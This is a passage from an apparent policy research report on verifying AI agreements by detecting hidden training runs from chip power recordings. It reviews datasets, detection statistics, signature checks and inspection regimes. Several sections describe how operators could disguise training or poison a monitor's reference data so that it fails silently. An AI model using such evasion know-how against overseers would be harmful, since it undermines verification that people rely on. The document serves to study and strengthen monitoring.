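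These are the largest systems in any of the public sets with both training and inference labels, and they show effects that can't appear in data from a single server. In the fine-tuning runs, the power swings became more pronounced as more servers had to exchange data and wait for one another. With 16 servers, the Stable Diffusion runs swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The swings during the training of Llama 3.1 405B were hundreds of times larger, at tens of megawatts.

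A classifier calibrated on the Kestrel profiles could look accurate just by labelling large jobs as training, because all the inference ran on one server and most of the training ran on several. The seismic database of 1993 had the same weakness, because its earthquakes were from Norway and its blasts were from the Czech Republic, so a classifier could learn to separate the regions instead. The single-server Stable Diffusion runs allow a comparison at equal job size, but then the two classes involve different kinds of model.

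*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains many more runs on smaller systems. It covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on four types of NVIDIA GPU, with power readings for each GPU every tenth of a second. The team varied one setting at a time, such as batch size, text length or the number of simultaneous requests, and stored the settings with each recording. Visitors can already explore the data online, and the team plans to release the complete set once the paper is accepted.

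Their inference runs include both prefill and decode, and some replay the timing of real requests to a commercial service. This fills part of the gap in Gargiulo and Kulp's set. The runs also show how varied the workloads labelled "inference" can be. When requests arrived sparsely or in bursts, the GPUs fell idle between them, and the range of power widened from about 20 watts to 1,100. When the team kept a fixed number of requests running, many started and finished together, so the power rose and fell in a regular cycle. A classifier that treats any regular cycle as training could mislabel that kind of inference. Seismologists had a similar problem on the Kola Peninsula, where "explosion" covered both long surface blasts and compact underground shots.

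*LLM-PowerTrace* also has a hidden difference between its classes, because Wang and colleagues measured power with one NVIDIA tool during fine-tuning and another during inference. If the tools time or smooth their readings differently, a classifier could learn to recognise the tool rather than the workload. In addition, one of the four GPU types, the L40S, appears only in the fine-tuning runs. Neither problem matters much for studying electricity demand, but anyone using the dataset to calibrate a detector would need to record some workloads of each kind with both tools.

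With both sets, it also matters whether a label describes a whole job or each moment within it. On Kestrel, the fine-tuning jobs spent about three minutes loading the model and data before training. The Stable Diffusion jobs also paused training at intervals to generate images and check their quality, which is inference. If a researcher cuts such a job into short windows and labels them all "training", some of the labels will be wrong. Wang and colleagues store the times of events within each run, so a user can label the phases separately. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by repeating a single task throughout each recording.

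### Labels without recordings, and simulated facilities

Companies and laboratories that run large clusters have published much bigger collections of job records. Vercellino and colleagues list one from the Shanghai AI Lab that covers 880,000 jobs over six months in 2023, including the initial training of language models, fine-tuning and inference. Another, from Microsoft's Azure cloud, records more than 44 million inference requests over nine days. These collections reflect real use far better than benchmarks chosen by researchers, but they contain little or no power data, much like catalogue entries for nuclear explosions that have no usable seismogram.

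Power measurements from whole AI facilities are even scarcer. A group of large cloud companies has published a power profile of a big training job, but Vercellino and colleagues point out that it covers only a few minutes and gives relative values instead of watts.

Kimpson and colleagues had no labelled facility recordings, so they simulated the power readings for their facility-level detector. They took the power signal for training from an existing model for studying grid stability. That model didn't include inference, so they built their own simulation of it and chose how strongly its power fluctuates. With a suitable meter, their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They deliberately made the inference noisy, which should make the test harder. But the false-alarm rate depends on how closely the simulated inference resembles real inference,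 which they couldn't check without labelled recordings.

The two classifier studies that separate training from inference on measured signals are limited to a single server, and the recordings Kimpson made to test monitoring over longer periods are too. The MIT and Kestrel datasets include jobs on several servers, but the MIT labels cover only training, and the Kestrel team did not test a classifier.

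| Collection | Channel | Chips | Classes | Runs | Largest system recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Telemetry, about 9 readings a second | V100 | 26 neural networks, all training | 3,430 | Several servers |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry, 1 reading a second | Nine NVIDIA models | Training, inference, other | 1,404 | One server, 8 GPUs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million samples a second | H200 | Training, inference, non-AI | 930 ordinary, 680 disguised | One GPU |
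| Kimpson | Current probe, continuous | One GPU | Training, inference, mixtures of both, non-AI | 62 (23.4 hours) | One GPU |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Telemetry, 10 readings a second | H100 | Training, fine-tuning, inference | Repeated benchmarks | 16 servers, 64 GPUs (training only) |
| Wang and colleagues | Telemetry, 10 readings a second | L40S, A100, H100, H200 | Fine-tuning, inference | 2,193 | One server, 4 GPUs in the main fine-tuning runs |

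## What labelled data would a verifier need?

A verifier has to define "training" before collecting examples of it. Training changes a model's parameters, so both full fine-tuning and LoRA count, although LoRA changes only a small set of added parameters. Some cases are harder to label because a sensor's recordings are cut into windows of a few seconds, while some training jobs run for many minutes between parameter updates, so a window may not contain an update.

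### Deciding what counts as training

Kimpson labels a five-second window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, from forward pass to update. Windows that contain only part of a step are left out of the detection rate. The table applies this rule to some common activities.

| Activity | What a five-second window contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a step every 1.2 seconds | At least three complete steps | Training |
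| LoRA with equally short steps | Complete steps that change only the add-on | Training |
| Training with a step every 20 seconds | Part of a step | Left out |
| Prefill for a chatbot | Forward passes only | Not training |
| A chatbot that makes one short update an hour | Almost always inference | Training in one or two windows an hour |
| Reinforcement learning, while the model generates answers | Token generation | Depends on whether generation is part of the step |

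The rule makes sense for scoring a detector, which can't be expected to find a signal that isn't in the window, but a verifier still has to judge the windows that the rule leaves out. The rule leaves out every window from the run with 20-second steps, so a reported detection rate of 100% would not measure performance on that run. A window has to be about twice as long as the step to be certain of containing a whole step wherever the recording starts.

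Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, makes this much harder. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers uses the same software as ordinary inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which this phase takes roughly 70%, 85% or over 90% of each step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%.

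The steps are also very long. In tests with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, *TAILROLL* (2026) reports a step of 3,135 seconds, including 1,946 seconds spent generating answers. About 390 consecutive five-second windows would therefore contain no training computation. To be certain to contain a complete step, a window would have to last about an hour and three-quarters. For a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, *SortedRL* (2026) reports that the generating phase alone takes 15 to 20 minutes.

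When a chip runs inference as part of a training job, a researcher could label those windows "inference", for what the chip is doing, or "training", for the job's purpose. A classifier trained on the first label could be right about every window while the verifier missed most of a training job. A classifier trained on the second would learn to flag signals that look like ordinary inference. The two labels differ even more if the operator puts generation and updates on separate chips, because some chips in the job then never run an update.

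A useful dataset would therefore store the purpose of the job, the chips that took part, and the time of each phase, so that a verifier could apply either definition later. The verifier could also score whole jobs, counting a job as flagged if the monitor flagged any part of it. Long recordings might reveal more than short windows. Gholipour and colleagues describe chips that finish their answers early and sit idle until the slowest one is done, and a sensor might detect this idling over many minutes.

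An agreement would also have to say whether a model may keep updating while it is in use, and how much. Rahman and Tajdari include this practice, called online learning, among their disguises, but an operator could do it openly to keep a product current.

Researchers have given opposite labels to runs that carry out every training step and then discard the update. Kimpson groups such runs with honest training, but a study of facility power by Kimpson and colleagues lists them as a non-training load. The first label is based on the computation and the second on its result. A power sensor records only the computation, so no amount of calibration will let a verifier use it to apply the second definition.

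### Training above a permitted size

An agreement might forbid only large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two rules that set thresholds by the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. Both relied on developers to report their own figures.

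One NVIDIA A100 GPU, at its peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, would take about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A recording from one chip can show that the chip is training, but the size of the run depends on how many chips worked on it and for how long. The label therefore needs the number of chips, the duration and the total number of operations. It also needs an identifier for the run, so that a job that stops and later resumes from saved parameters counts once.

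It would be convenient if a power meter could supply the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it can't do so reliably. They write a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the overhead. The meter records only P. The operator can change r through the number format, the data values and the clock speed, so the same power can correspond to very different amounts of computation.

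β measures the uncertainty. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power recording can't rule out, divided by the amount the machine could do in that time using its declared number format. On A100s, β was 1.16 in the worst case, which assumes that every unknown favours the operator at once. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A specific schedule designed to match the declared energy use could still hide enough computation for a β of at least 0.41. With the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work, β fell to 0.059.

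At a facility that could perform 10²⁶ operations during the monitored period, a β of 0.41 would leave room for a hidden run four times the European threshold, while a β of 0.059 would leave room for one just over half the threshold. A verifier enforcing a size limit would need recordings with known operation counts as well as known classes, just as seismologists needed separate calibrations to recognise an explosion and to estimate its yield.

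### What the recordings have to cover

A labelled set should include the work that honest operators actually run, as well as the training that an agreement forbids. At a minimum, that means varying:

- the chips, including every model at the monitored sites. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs, and name AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips among the gaps;
- the cluster size, from a single server to thousands of linked chips, with both training and inference at each size;
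- the models, including image and speech models, and language models as large as those in commercial use. The largest that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters;
- the training settings, such as the method, the batch size, the time between updates, and how often the job pauses to save its parameters;
- the serving pattern, including the number of simultaneous requests, the length of prompts and answers, and the timing of requests;
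- non-AI work, such as simulations, graphics, data processing and idle chips;
- permitted work that resembles training.

Each of these factors multiplies the number of possible settings. Wang and colleagues varied the number of simultaneous requests over nine levels, the prompt and answer lengths over five combinations, and the clock speed over six levels. For each model and chip, changing one factor at a time takes about 20 settings, but testing every combination would take 270. Recording only the extremes would miss the settings where power changes fastest. Wang and colleagues found that this happened with a moderate number of requests, because a heavily loaded GPU stays close to its power limit.

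The labelled data probably doesn't need to cover every difference between workloads. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a model probably produces much the same chip activity whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. The paper also says that a small number of workload types are likely to account for much of the inference at large data centres. How finely to divide those types is an open question. One of the paper's examples specifies the model, the number format and a cluster of 128 H100 GPUs.

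Job logs can help a verifier decide what to record first, even when they contain no power data. Vercellino and colleagues mention one from the Chinese company Alibaba that covers 6,500 GPUs over two months.

Permitted work that resembles training deserves more recordings than its share of use would suggest, because that is where false alarms are most likely. The 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari tested show where to look. The table compares their arithmetic intensity (calculations per byte of memory traffic) with the range for training:

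| Type of work | Configurations | Relation to the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill with small language models | 115 | Can match training almost exactly |
| Image recognition with convolutional networks | 95 | Enters the range as the batch grows |
| Decode | 30 | Stays limited by memory |
| Image recognition with transformers | 19 | Enters the range even with one image at a time |
| Models with different number formats | 18 | Moves with the format |
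| Training program without the backward pass or update | 9 | Closest to training in what it computes |

The 101 configurations inside the training range make up 35% of the total, but this share can't be used to estimate how much real work looks like training, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases and used small models such as GPT-2. The table does show which kinds of permitted work a labelled data set must include.

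### How many independent runs

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent runs of permitted work. Its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Certifying a false-alarm rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it takes about 4,700. The same formula applies to missed training runs, so 300 training runs with no misses show that the detection rate is at least 99%.

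These figures apply only to independent runs. Rahman and Tajdari made 537 runs of inference and other non-training work, averaging about 19 windows each, or roughly 10,200 windows in total. If a classifier flagged none of them, counting windows would give an upper limit of 0.03% on its false-alarm rate, and counting runs would give 0.6%. But many runs repeat the same program, and there were only 56 distinct non-training workloads, so the limit for an unfamiliar workload would be about 5%. Their classifier did raise false alarms, so its actual limits are higher.

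Statisticians estimate how much related recordings are worth with the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of windows per run and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of windows from the same run. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,200 windows are worth about 1,020 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth no more than the 537 runs.

Finding 3,000 cases that differ in the ways real work differs is much harder than getting the computing time to run them. Rahman and Tajdari's runs averaged five GPU-minutes, so 3,000 similar runs would take about 250 GPU-hours. A verifier who wanted the same guarantee separately for each of ten chip models would need 30,000 runs.

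The cases must also resemble the work at the monitored site. Three thousand quiet runs of decode on one server could meet the statistical requirement without showing anything about a cluster that runs prefill.

### How many alarms would be correct

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. If π is the share of jobs that are undeclared training, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

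share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a verifier makes one decision per job at Rahman and Tajdari's rates (98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms), and 100 of every 10,000 jobs are undeclared training. The classifier would flag 99 of those 100 jobs and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

| Undeclared training among all jobs | Correct alarms at a 3.06% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
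|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 25% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 50% |

A verifier could tolerate many false alarms if they were easy to check, just as the test-ban organisation tolerates the roughly 5,000 events a year that its data centre doesn't screen out. But if every alarm led to an inspection of a company's servers, a 3% false-alarm rate would soon become a serious burden.

A second sensor would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If it also had the same error rates, about 91% of jobs flagged by both sensors would be training in the 1% case. But a prefill job that resembles training in a chip's telemetry may also resemble it in a current probe's readings. To find out how often the mistakes coincide, a verifier would need labelled recordings made by both sensors at the same time.

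### The missing recordings of whole facilities

The shortage is most serious for power meters that cover a whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues used a simulation instead of real recordings. In it, one large job, either training or inference, accounts for 90% of the AI work's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The small runs are present in both cases, so the detector has to find the large run among them.

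Their training signal alternates between computing and communication 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during communication. The rhythm also drifts, as it does in practice when chips overheat or network links become congested.

To follow the drift, the team borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research called Viterbi tracking. They divide each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and calculate how strong each frequency is in each frame. The tracker then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. Its score is

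V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame j. L measures how far the strength of that frequency is above the frame's median, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum subtracts one point for every frequency step the path moves between frames. A drifting rhythm still scores well because the path can follow it, while noise scores poorly because its strongest frequency keeps jumping. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

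At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised training run when the drift was moderate and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed frequency, fell from 98% to 59% after a small drift.

Detection fell to 33% when the meter took one reading a second instead of the required two. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. Detection also fell by about half when the simulated power equipment blocked nearly all the signal around the training rhythm.

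These figures leave the false-alarm rate uncertain even within the simulation. The team set each threshold so that at most two of 200 simulated recordings without the large training run exceeded it. With so few recordings, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 3.6%. At 1%, a facility would produce about three false alarms a day. The team also tested a rule that combines a whole day's recordings, which raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Collecting recordings from that many real days at one facility would take more than five years, and days at the same site wouldn't be fully independent.

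Some ordinary loads could cause many more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues built three other classifiers, which separated simulated training from inference perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on five loads that weren't training: a run that discards its updates, a run that only calculates gradients, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

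The loads were simulated too, but some have real counterparts. On an A100, the team measured the card's own power management cycling 0.31 to 0.45 times a second, which is within the range the tracker searches. This overlap may matter less at a large site. If 10,000 controllers cycle independently, their combined swing is only about 100 times that of one controller, whereas 10,000 chips training in step produce a swing 10,000 times that of one chip.

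Inference could be a bigger problem if many servers work in step, as they might when processing a large batch of documents. With a fixed number of requests, Wang and colleagues recorded a regular cycle that takes about as long as one answer. If answers took one second, the cycle would fall in the middle of the training range. The tracker would also detect fine-tuning and small training jobs, which a facility might have permission to run.

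Only measured recordings can show how often such loads occur and how strongly they reach the meter. Kimpson and colleagues used a training model that takes its values from published measurements. Its developers say its output broadly resembles public power recordings, but they couldn't test it quantitatively because companies keep facility measurements private. The inference model, which Kimpson and colleagues built themselves, has even weaker support.

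To set a threshold at a real site, a verifier would need power recordings from periods when someone could establish independently that no forbidden training was running. Recordings from a single GPU can't replace these. On one A100, which never has to wait for other chips, the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of power-based training detection. The simulated rate of 1% can't replace a measurement at whole facilities.

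## Can a verifier calibrate on permitted workloads alone?

A verifier could avoid collecting examples of every kind of training by recording only the work the operator has declared and flagging whatever looks different. The outlier test that seismologists designed for regions with no recorded explosions works the same way. In a small trial on one chip, recordings of permitted work were enough to set up a monitor. But the verifier still needs some known cases of training to check that the monitor works.

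### Whose chips, and which examples

Scher and Thiergart compare two approaches in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In what they call the default approach, a country records many kinds of labelled work on its own chips, trains a classifier on the recordings, and applies it to another country's chips. The recordings have to include AI training, and preferably any disguises the verifier expects. Gargiulo and Kulp's random forest is a classifier of this type.

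The monitored country may use different model designs and software, or even chips of its own design, so the classifier may not work there. The country can also run any code it likes. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator that throttled its training to look like inference would need twice as long or twice as many chips, and a determined government might accept that.

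Their alternative is a signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code and confirm that the chips are running a permitted workload, such as inference with a particular model, while recording the chips' power draw or other activity. Afterwards, the verifier no longer sees the code and only checks that new readings stay close to the recording. The recording comes from the chips and software actually in use, so it doesn't have to transfer to different equipment. The check also makes cheating harder, because hidden training must resemble one of the declared workloads, not merely look unlike training.

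The main drawback is that inspectors need access to sensitive code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a while, with limits on their contact with home. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they have seen could be out of date within months or a couple of years. The operator could also run the model on harmless prompts while the inspectors record the signal, since the content of the prompts probably makes little difference to it. But each new type of workload with its own signature would require another round of access.

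Earlier work on shared computing clusters gives some reason to expect that signatures are distinctive. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, identified particular programs from the power draw of a rack of computers, with a precision of up to 97%. They wanted to catch people misusing the machines for personal gain. Scher and Thiergart point out that such studies did not test the method against users trying to disguise their programs.

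*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hybrid in which the verifier runs the declared workloads on similar hardware in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have secured, and records the signatures. This keeps the operator from tampering with the recording session, but signatures recorded on the cluster must also hold for the data centre. Hidden backdoors in the cluster's hardware could also make the signatures unreliable. Alternatively, the operator might calculate the expected signatures from a model of the workload.

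| Approach | What the verifier records | Where | What has to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Permitted work, training and expected disguises | The verifier's chips | The classifier, to the operator's chips, software and models, and to disguises nobody expected |
| Signature check | Every declared workload | The operator's chips | The signatures, to later days on the same chips |
| Hybrid | Every declared workload | A trusted cluster | The signatures, to the operator's chips |

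Baker and colleagues would use the signatures for compute accounting, adding up the chip-hours that match declared work and checking whether the rest could support a large training run. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and the verifier can match 98% of the chip-hours. The unexplained 2% equals 200 chips running for all 100 days. This calculation would fail if an operator could run a declared workload in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. Baker and colleagues recommend investigating whether that is possible.

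A matching signature also doesn't prove that the declared work took place. Kimpson and colleagues note that a power meter alone can't establish this, so the verifier needs a separate method, such as re-running part of the work.

### A monitor fitted only to declared work

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with sensors outside the chip, so he ran one. He clamped a current probe to a supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 and made 62 recordings totalling 23.4 hours. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time, with a small language model of 168 million parameters. He also recorded ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI work.

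The monitor works as follows:

1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and calculate 25 features of each, none of which depends on the overall size of the signal.
2. Fit an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work (340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idle time). The forest repeatedly splits the data at random. A window that differs from the others ends up alone after only a few splits, and gets a high score.
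3. Set the threshold on 340 other windows, half decode and half idle, recorded on a separate day. Kimpson chose the score that 5% of these windows exceed, which was 0.629.
4. Score a new five-second window every second. Start an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and end it after five in a row that don't.

The recordings in steps 2 and 3 together form the reference. No examples of training went into it.

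For the main test, Kimpson used a day of recordings he had kept out of the reference. It contained 192 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. He left out four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. He counted these as detections because the monitor flagged few of the training-free windows between episodes. The remaining 141 episodes each set off a new alarm, with a median delay of three seconds.

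All the episodes on the test day used the same disguise, in which the chip alternates between training and inference. In recordings of the other disguises, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, but this is weaker evidence because those recordings came from the days used to develop the method.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Decode accounted for 0.475 hours, with no alarms, and there was no prefill. The 3 / n formula used for independent runs, with hours in place of runs, puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 / 0.475, or about 6.3 alarms an hour. A busy chip could therefore produce between zero and about 150 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take three days of decode without an alarm, or slightly more if alarms come in clusters.

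Kimpson also trained a classifier on labelled recordings from the same GPU, including recordings of training. It too detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the same half-hour of decode. The signature check, which had no examples of training to learn from, raised none, though the difference is too small to show which method is better. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from the same GPU. A verifier following the default approach would have to train it on other chips, and classifiers fitted to other recordings were less dependable in his tests.

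But its margin was thin. Declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run. The threshold came from two recordings of about 14 minutes each. When he resampled them, the threshold varied from 0.545 to 0.641, and the best-hidden training run scored as low as 0.658. A different pair of recordings could have put the threshold above some of that run's scores.

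### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then changed the reference to see how the check fails. He calls a failure loud if the monitor raises alarms on declared work, and silent if it misses hidden training without raising any alarms.

Leaving a workload out of the whole reference keeps the monitor in alarm almost constantly while that workload runs. With only decode in both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Of the 188 training episodes, 164 began while an alarm was already on, so an alarm gave the verifier almost no information. With prefill left out, the monitor flagged every prefill window. A workload can be left out without any cheating, for example if the operator declares three kinds of work and the inspectors record only one. The verifier will soon notice the problem and can record the missing work.

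Silent failures are more dangerous, and they can arise in two ways. First, the threshold depends on the highest scores among the recordings used to set it. If some of those recordings don't resemble any used to fit the forest, they score high and raise the threshold, possibly above the scores of training. Second, if the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest will score training as normal. An operator could cause either problem by secretly training during the recording session.

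A badly built reference can make a monitor fail silently even if everyone is honest. In one of Kimpson's examples, both parts of the reference contained only declared work but didn't cover the same kinds of work. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared decode or idle time. It also stopped flagging prefill, which was missing from the reference, so no false alarms revealed that gap. A verifier who judged this monitor by its false alarms would think it was working perfectly.

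To prevent contamination, the verifier has to witness both the recordings used for the fit and those used to set the threshold, and make sure that the chip runs only the declared work. Kimpson made all the recordings himself, so his experiment doesn't show whether inspectors could do this. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how much access inspectors would need to be confident that the chip is running the code they are reading.

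The reference should also span several sessions, because the signal from the same work changes from day to day. Before relying on the monitor, the verifier can test it on declared work kept out of the reference. An alarm would reveal a gap in the reference, but a lack of alarms could mean either that the reference is broad enough or that the alarm threshold is too high.

To tell a working monitor from one that stays silent even during training, the verifier needs a positive control, a known case of training that the monitor should flag. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the silent one flagged 0.17%, so one short training run would have revealed the fault.

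Ordinary training is an easy control, however, because it resembles the declared work less than well-disguised training does. A monitor with a raised threshold may still flag ordinary training while missing the disguised kind. The control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training that concerns the verifier. This means the verifier still has to anticipate disguises to some extent, which the signature check was supposed to make unnecessary. A few controls can reveal that a monitor is unable to detect training, but they can't establish that its detection rate is high.

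### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means the chip ran something unlike its declared work, which may or may not have been training. During undeclared non-AI work, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarms. A higher score isn't stronger evidence of training, because training and non-AI work scored in the same range. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, so an alarm doesn't show that the run produced a trained model.

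Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under international nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared workload. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors review the relevant code and decide whether the operator has broken the agreement or the verifier needs a new signature. They leave open how much access inspectors should get after an alarm and how often inspectors could ask for it.

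The check makes most sense if the agreement requires operators to declare everything they run. Any undeclared work is then an anomaly by rule, so the verifier doesn't have to prove that it was training. Declaring everything could be a heavy burden for a cloud company whose customers run their own programs. The verifier would not need a separate detector for every workload, because a single forest accepted decode, prefill and idle time together. But these were three activities of one small model on one chip. Kimpson did not test how the reference, or the effort of recording it, would grow for an operator serving many models.

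### The same problem with nuclear warheads

Inspectors verifying nuclear disarmament would also have to rely on a reference supplied by the country they are checking. Past arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers. Future treaties might limit the warheads themselves, and inspectors would then need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design.

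Yan and Glaser (2015) review two approaches in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*. The attribute approach checks for agreed properties, such as more than two kilograms of plutonium. The template approach records the radiation from a reference warhead, usually its gamma rays, and compares later warheads with it. A workload classifier resembles the attribute approach because it looks for general features of training, while a signature check is a form of template. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and well suited to inspecting many items of the same type. In a blind experiment, one instrument correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components.

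Templates have a specificity problem too. In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) call it an open question whether the signatures are unique, or whether a country could build a hoax object that imitates one. The template also contains secret design information, so inspectors see only a yes or a no, and both sides have to trust the equipment that produces the answer.

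Yan and Glaser say the most fundamental difficulty is making sure the reference warhead is authentic. If a country supplied a fake, later fakes of the same kind would match the template. They suggest choosing reference warheads at random from those the country has declared, including those deployed on missiles, and perhaps averaging several measurements. To cheat, the country would need fakes throughout the group inspectors choose from.

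Inspectors could also choose chips and recording times at random, but random selection would protect them less than it does with warheads. A warhead stays the same while inspectors measure it, but an operator can change what a chip is running within seconds, so inspectors would also have to verify the software throughout the recording.

Templates can show that several warheads are identical, or that one has not changed since the last inspection, even without an authenticated reference. An unwitnessed power recording could similarly help a verifier notice that a chip's work has changed, but it would not show that the original work was permitted.

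## Who could supply the workload data, and how could they be checked?

A verifier needs recordings from the kind of site it will monitor, with labels it has reason to believe. Getting both from one source is hard. Cloud providers keep records from very large clusters but usually can't see what their customers run. AI developers know what they run, but they are the companies a verifier would be checking. A researcher with one instrumented chip can label every recording correctly, but the largest training runs use more than a hundred thousand chips.

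| Supplier | Scale | How it knows the label | Reason to mislabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Tens of thousands of chips | Customers' declarations, or its own test runs | Keeping a large customer |
| AI developer | Over 100,000 chips | Its own code and job logs | Hiding a training run, or understating its size |
| Chip maker | Its own test systems | Runs it makes itself | Making monitoring look more reliable than it is |
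| Public supercomputing centre | Hundreds of GPUs | Its own runs, or users' stated purposes | Little for its own runs, though users may misstate theirs |
| Independent test rig | One GPU so far | Runs that researchers make on it | Little, apart from wanting a good result |
| Standard benchmark | Any system that can run it | Published code and data | Little, because others can repeat the run |
| Inspectors on site | The operator's own chips | Reading the code and watching it run | The operator may swap the code; the inspectors' government may want to find a violation |

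### Cloud providers

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. Providers record which hardware each customer rents and for how long, because the bill depends on it. Customers can hardly falsify these records. Providers also measure power and the network traffic between servers to keep their clusters running well. Some record how busy each chip is and how much it uses its memory. These chip readings are harder to get if the customer rents bare machines and installs all the software, although the provider still controls the network.

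The provider normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, so it lacks labels for the workloads it records. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they run. They also suggest that providers run or simulate known workloads on every type of cluster they offer that could train a leading model. Most providers specialise in a few types, so there could be few to test, and companies with similar hardware could pool their recordings. But test runs tend to use more uniform software and data than customers' workloads, which makes them easier to classify. Large tests would also be expensive, since the provider couldn't rent out the chips during them.

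Billing records alone can sometimes rule out a large training run. A customer who rents 100 A100s for 30 days can perform at most about 8 × 10²² operations on them, less than 1% of the European threshold of 10²⁵. The provider can therefore label that customer's work "below the threshold" without knowing what it was. The label does not rule out smaller training runs, or work on chips the customer rents elsewhere.

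Labelling a job by its appearance would be riskier. Heim and colleagues expect a leading training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with little internet traffic. If a provider labelled every such job "training" and then fitted a classifier to the same readings, the classifier would learn to reproduce the provider's guesses. Seismologists face the same circularity with the 13 Chinese tests they know only from seismic recordings.

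A provider that shares the records could lose its customers' trust. Foreign customers may fear, with some reason, that a government will demand their data. In 2022 the American government used a surveillance law to get access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European privacy law also limits the purposes for which a company may process personal data.

Many AI developers own their data centres, so the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues warn that the two sides may then collude, and suggest whistleblower protections or direct inspections by the regulator. An outside verifier would have to treat such a company's records as self-reported.

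### Developers and chip makers

A developer can label a recording in more detail than anyone else, because its logs can show when each phase of a job began and ended. It also has the most to lose by sharing, because even a recording that contains no code can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from physical signals. Other studies reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work among specialised parts. A meter that takes infrequent readings for a whole building should reveal much less, but a developer would probably want evidence of that before sharing them.

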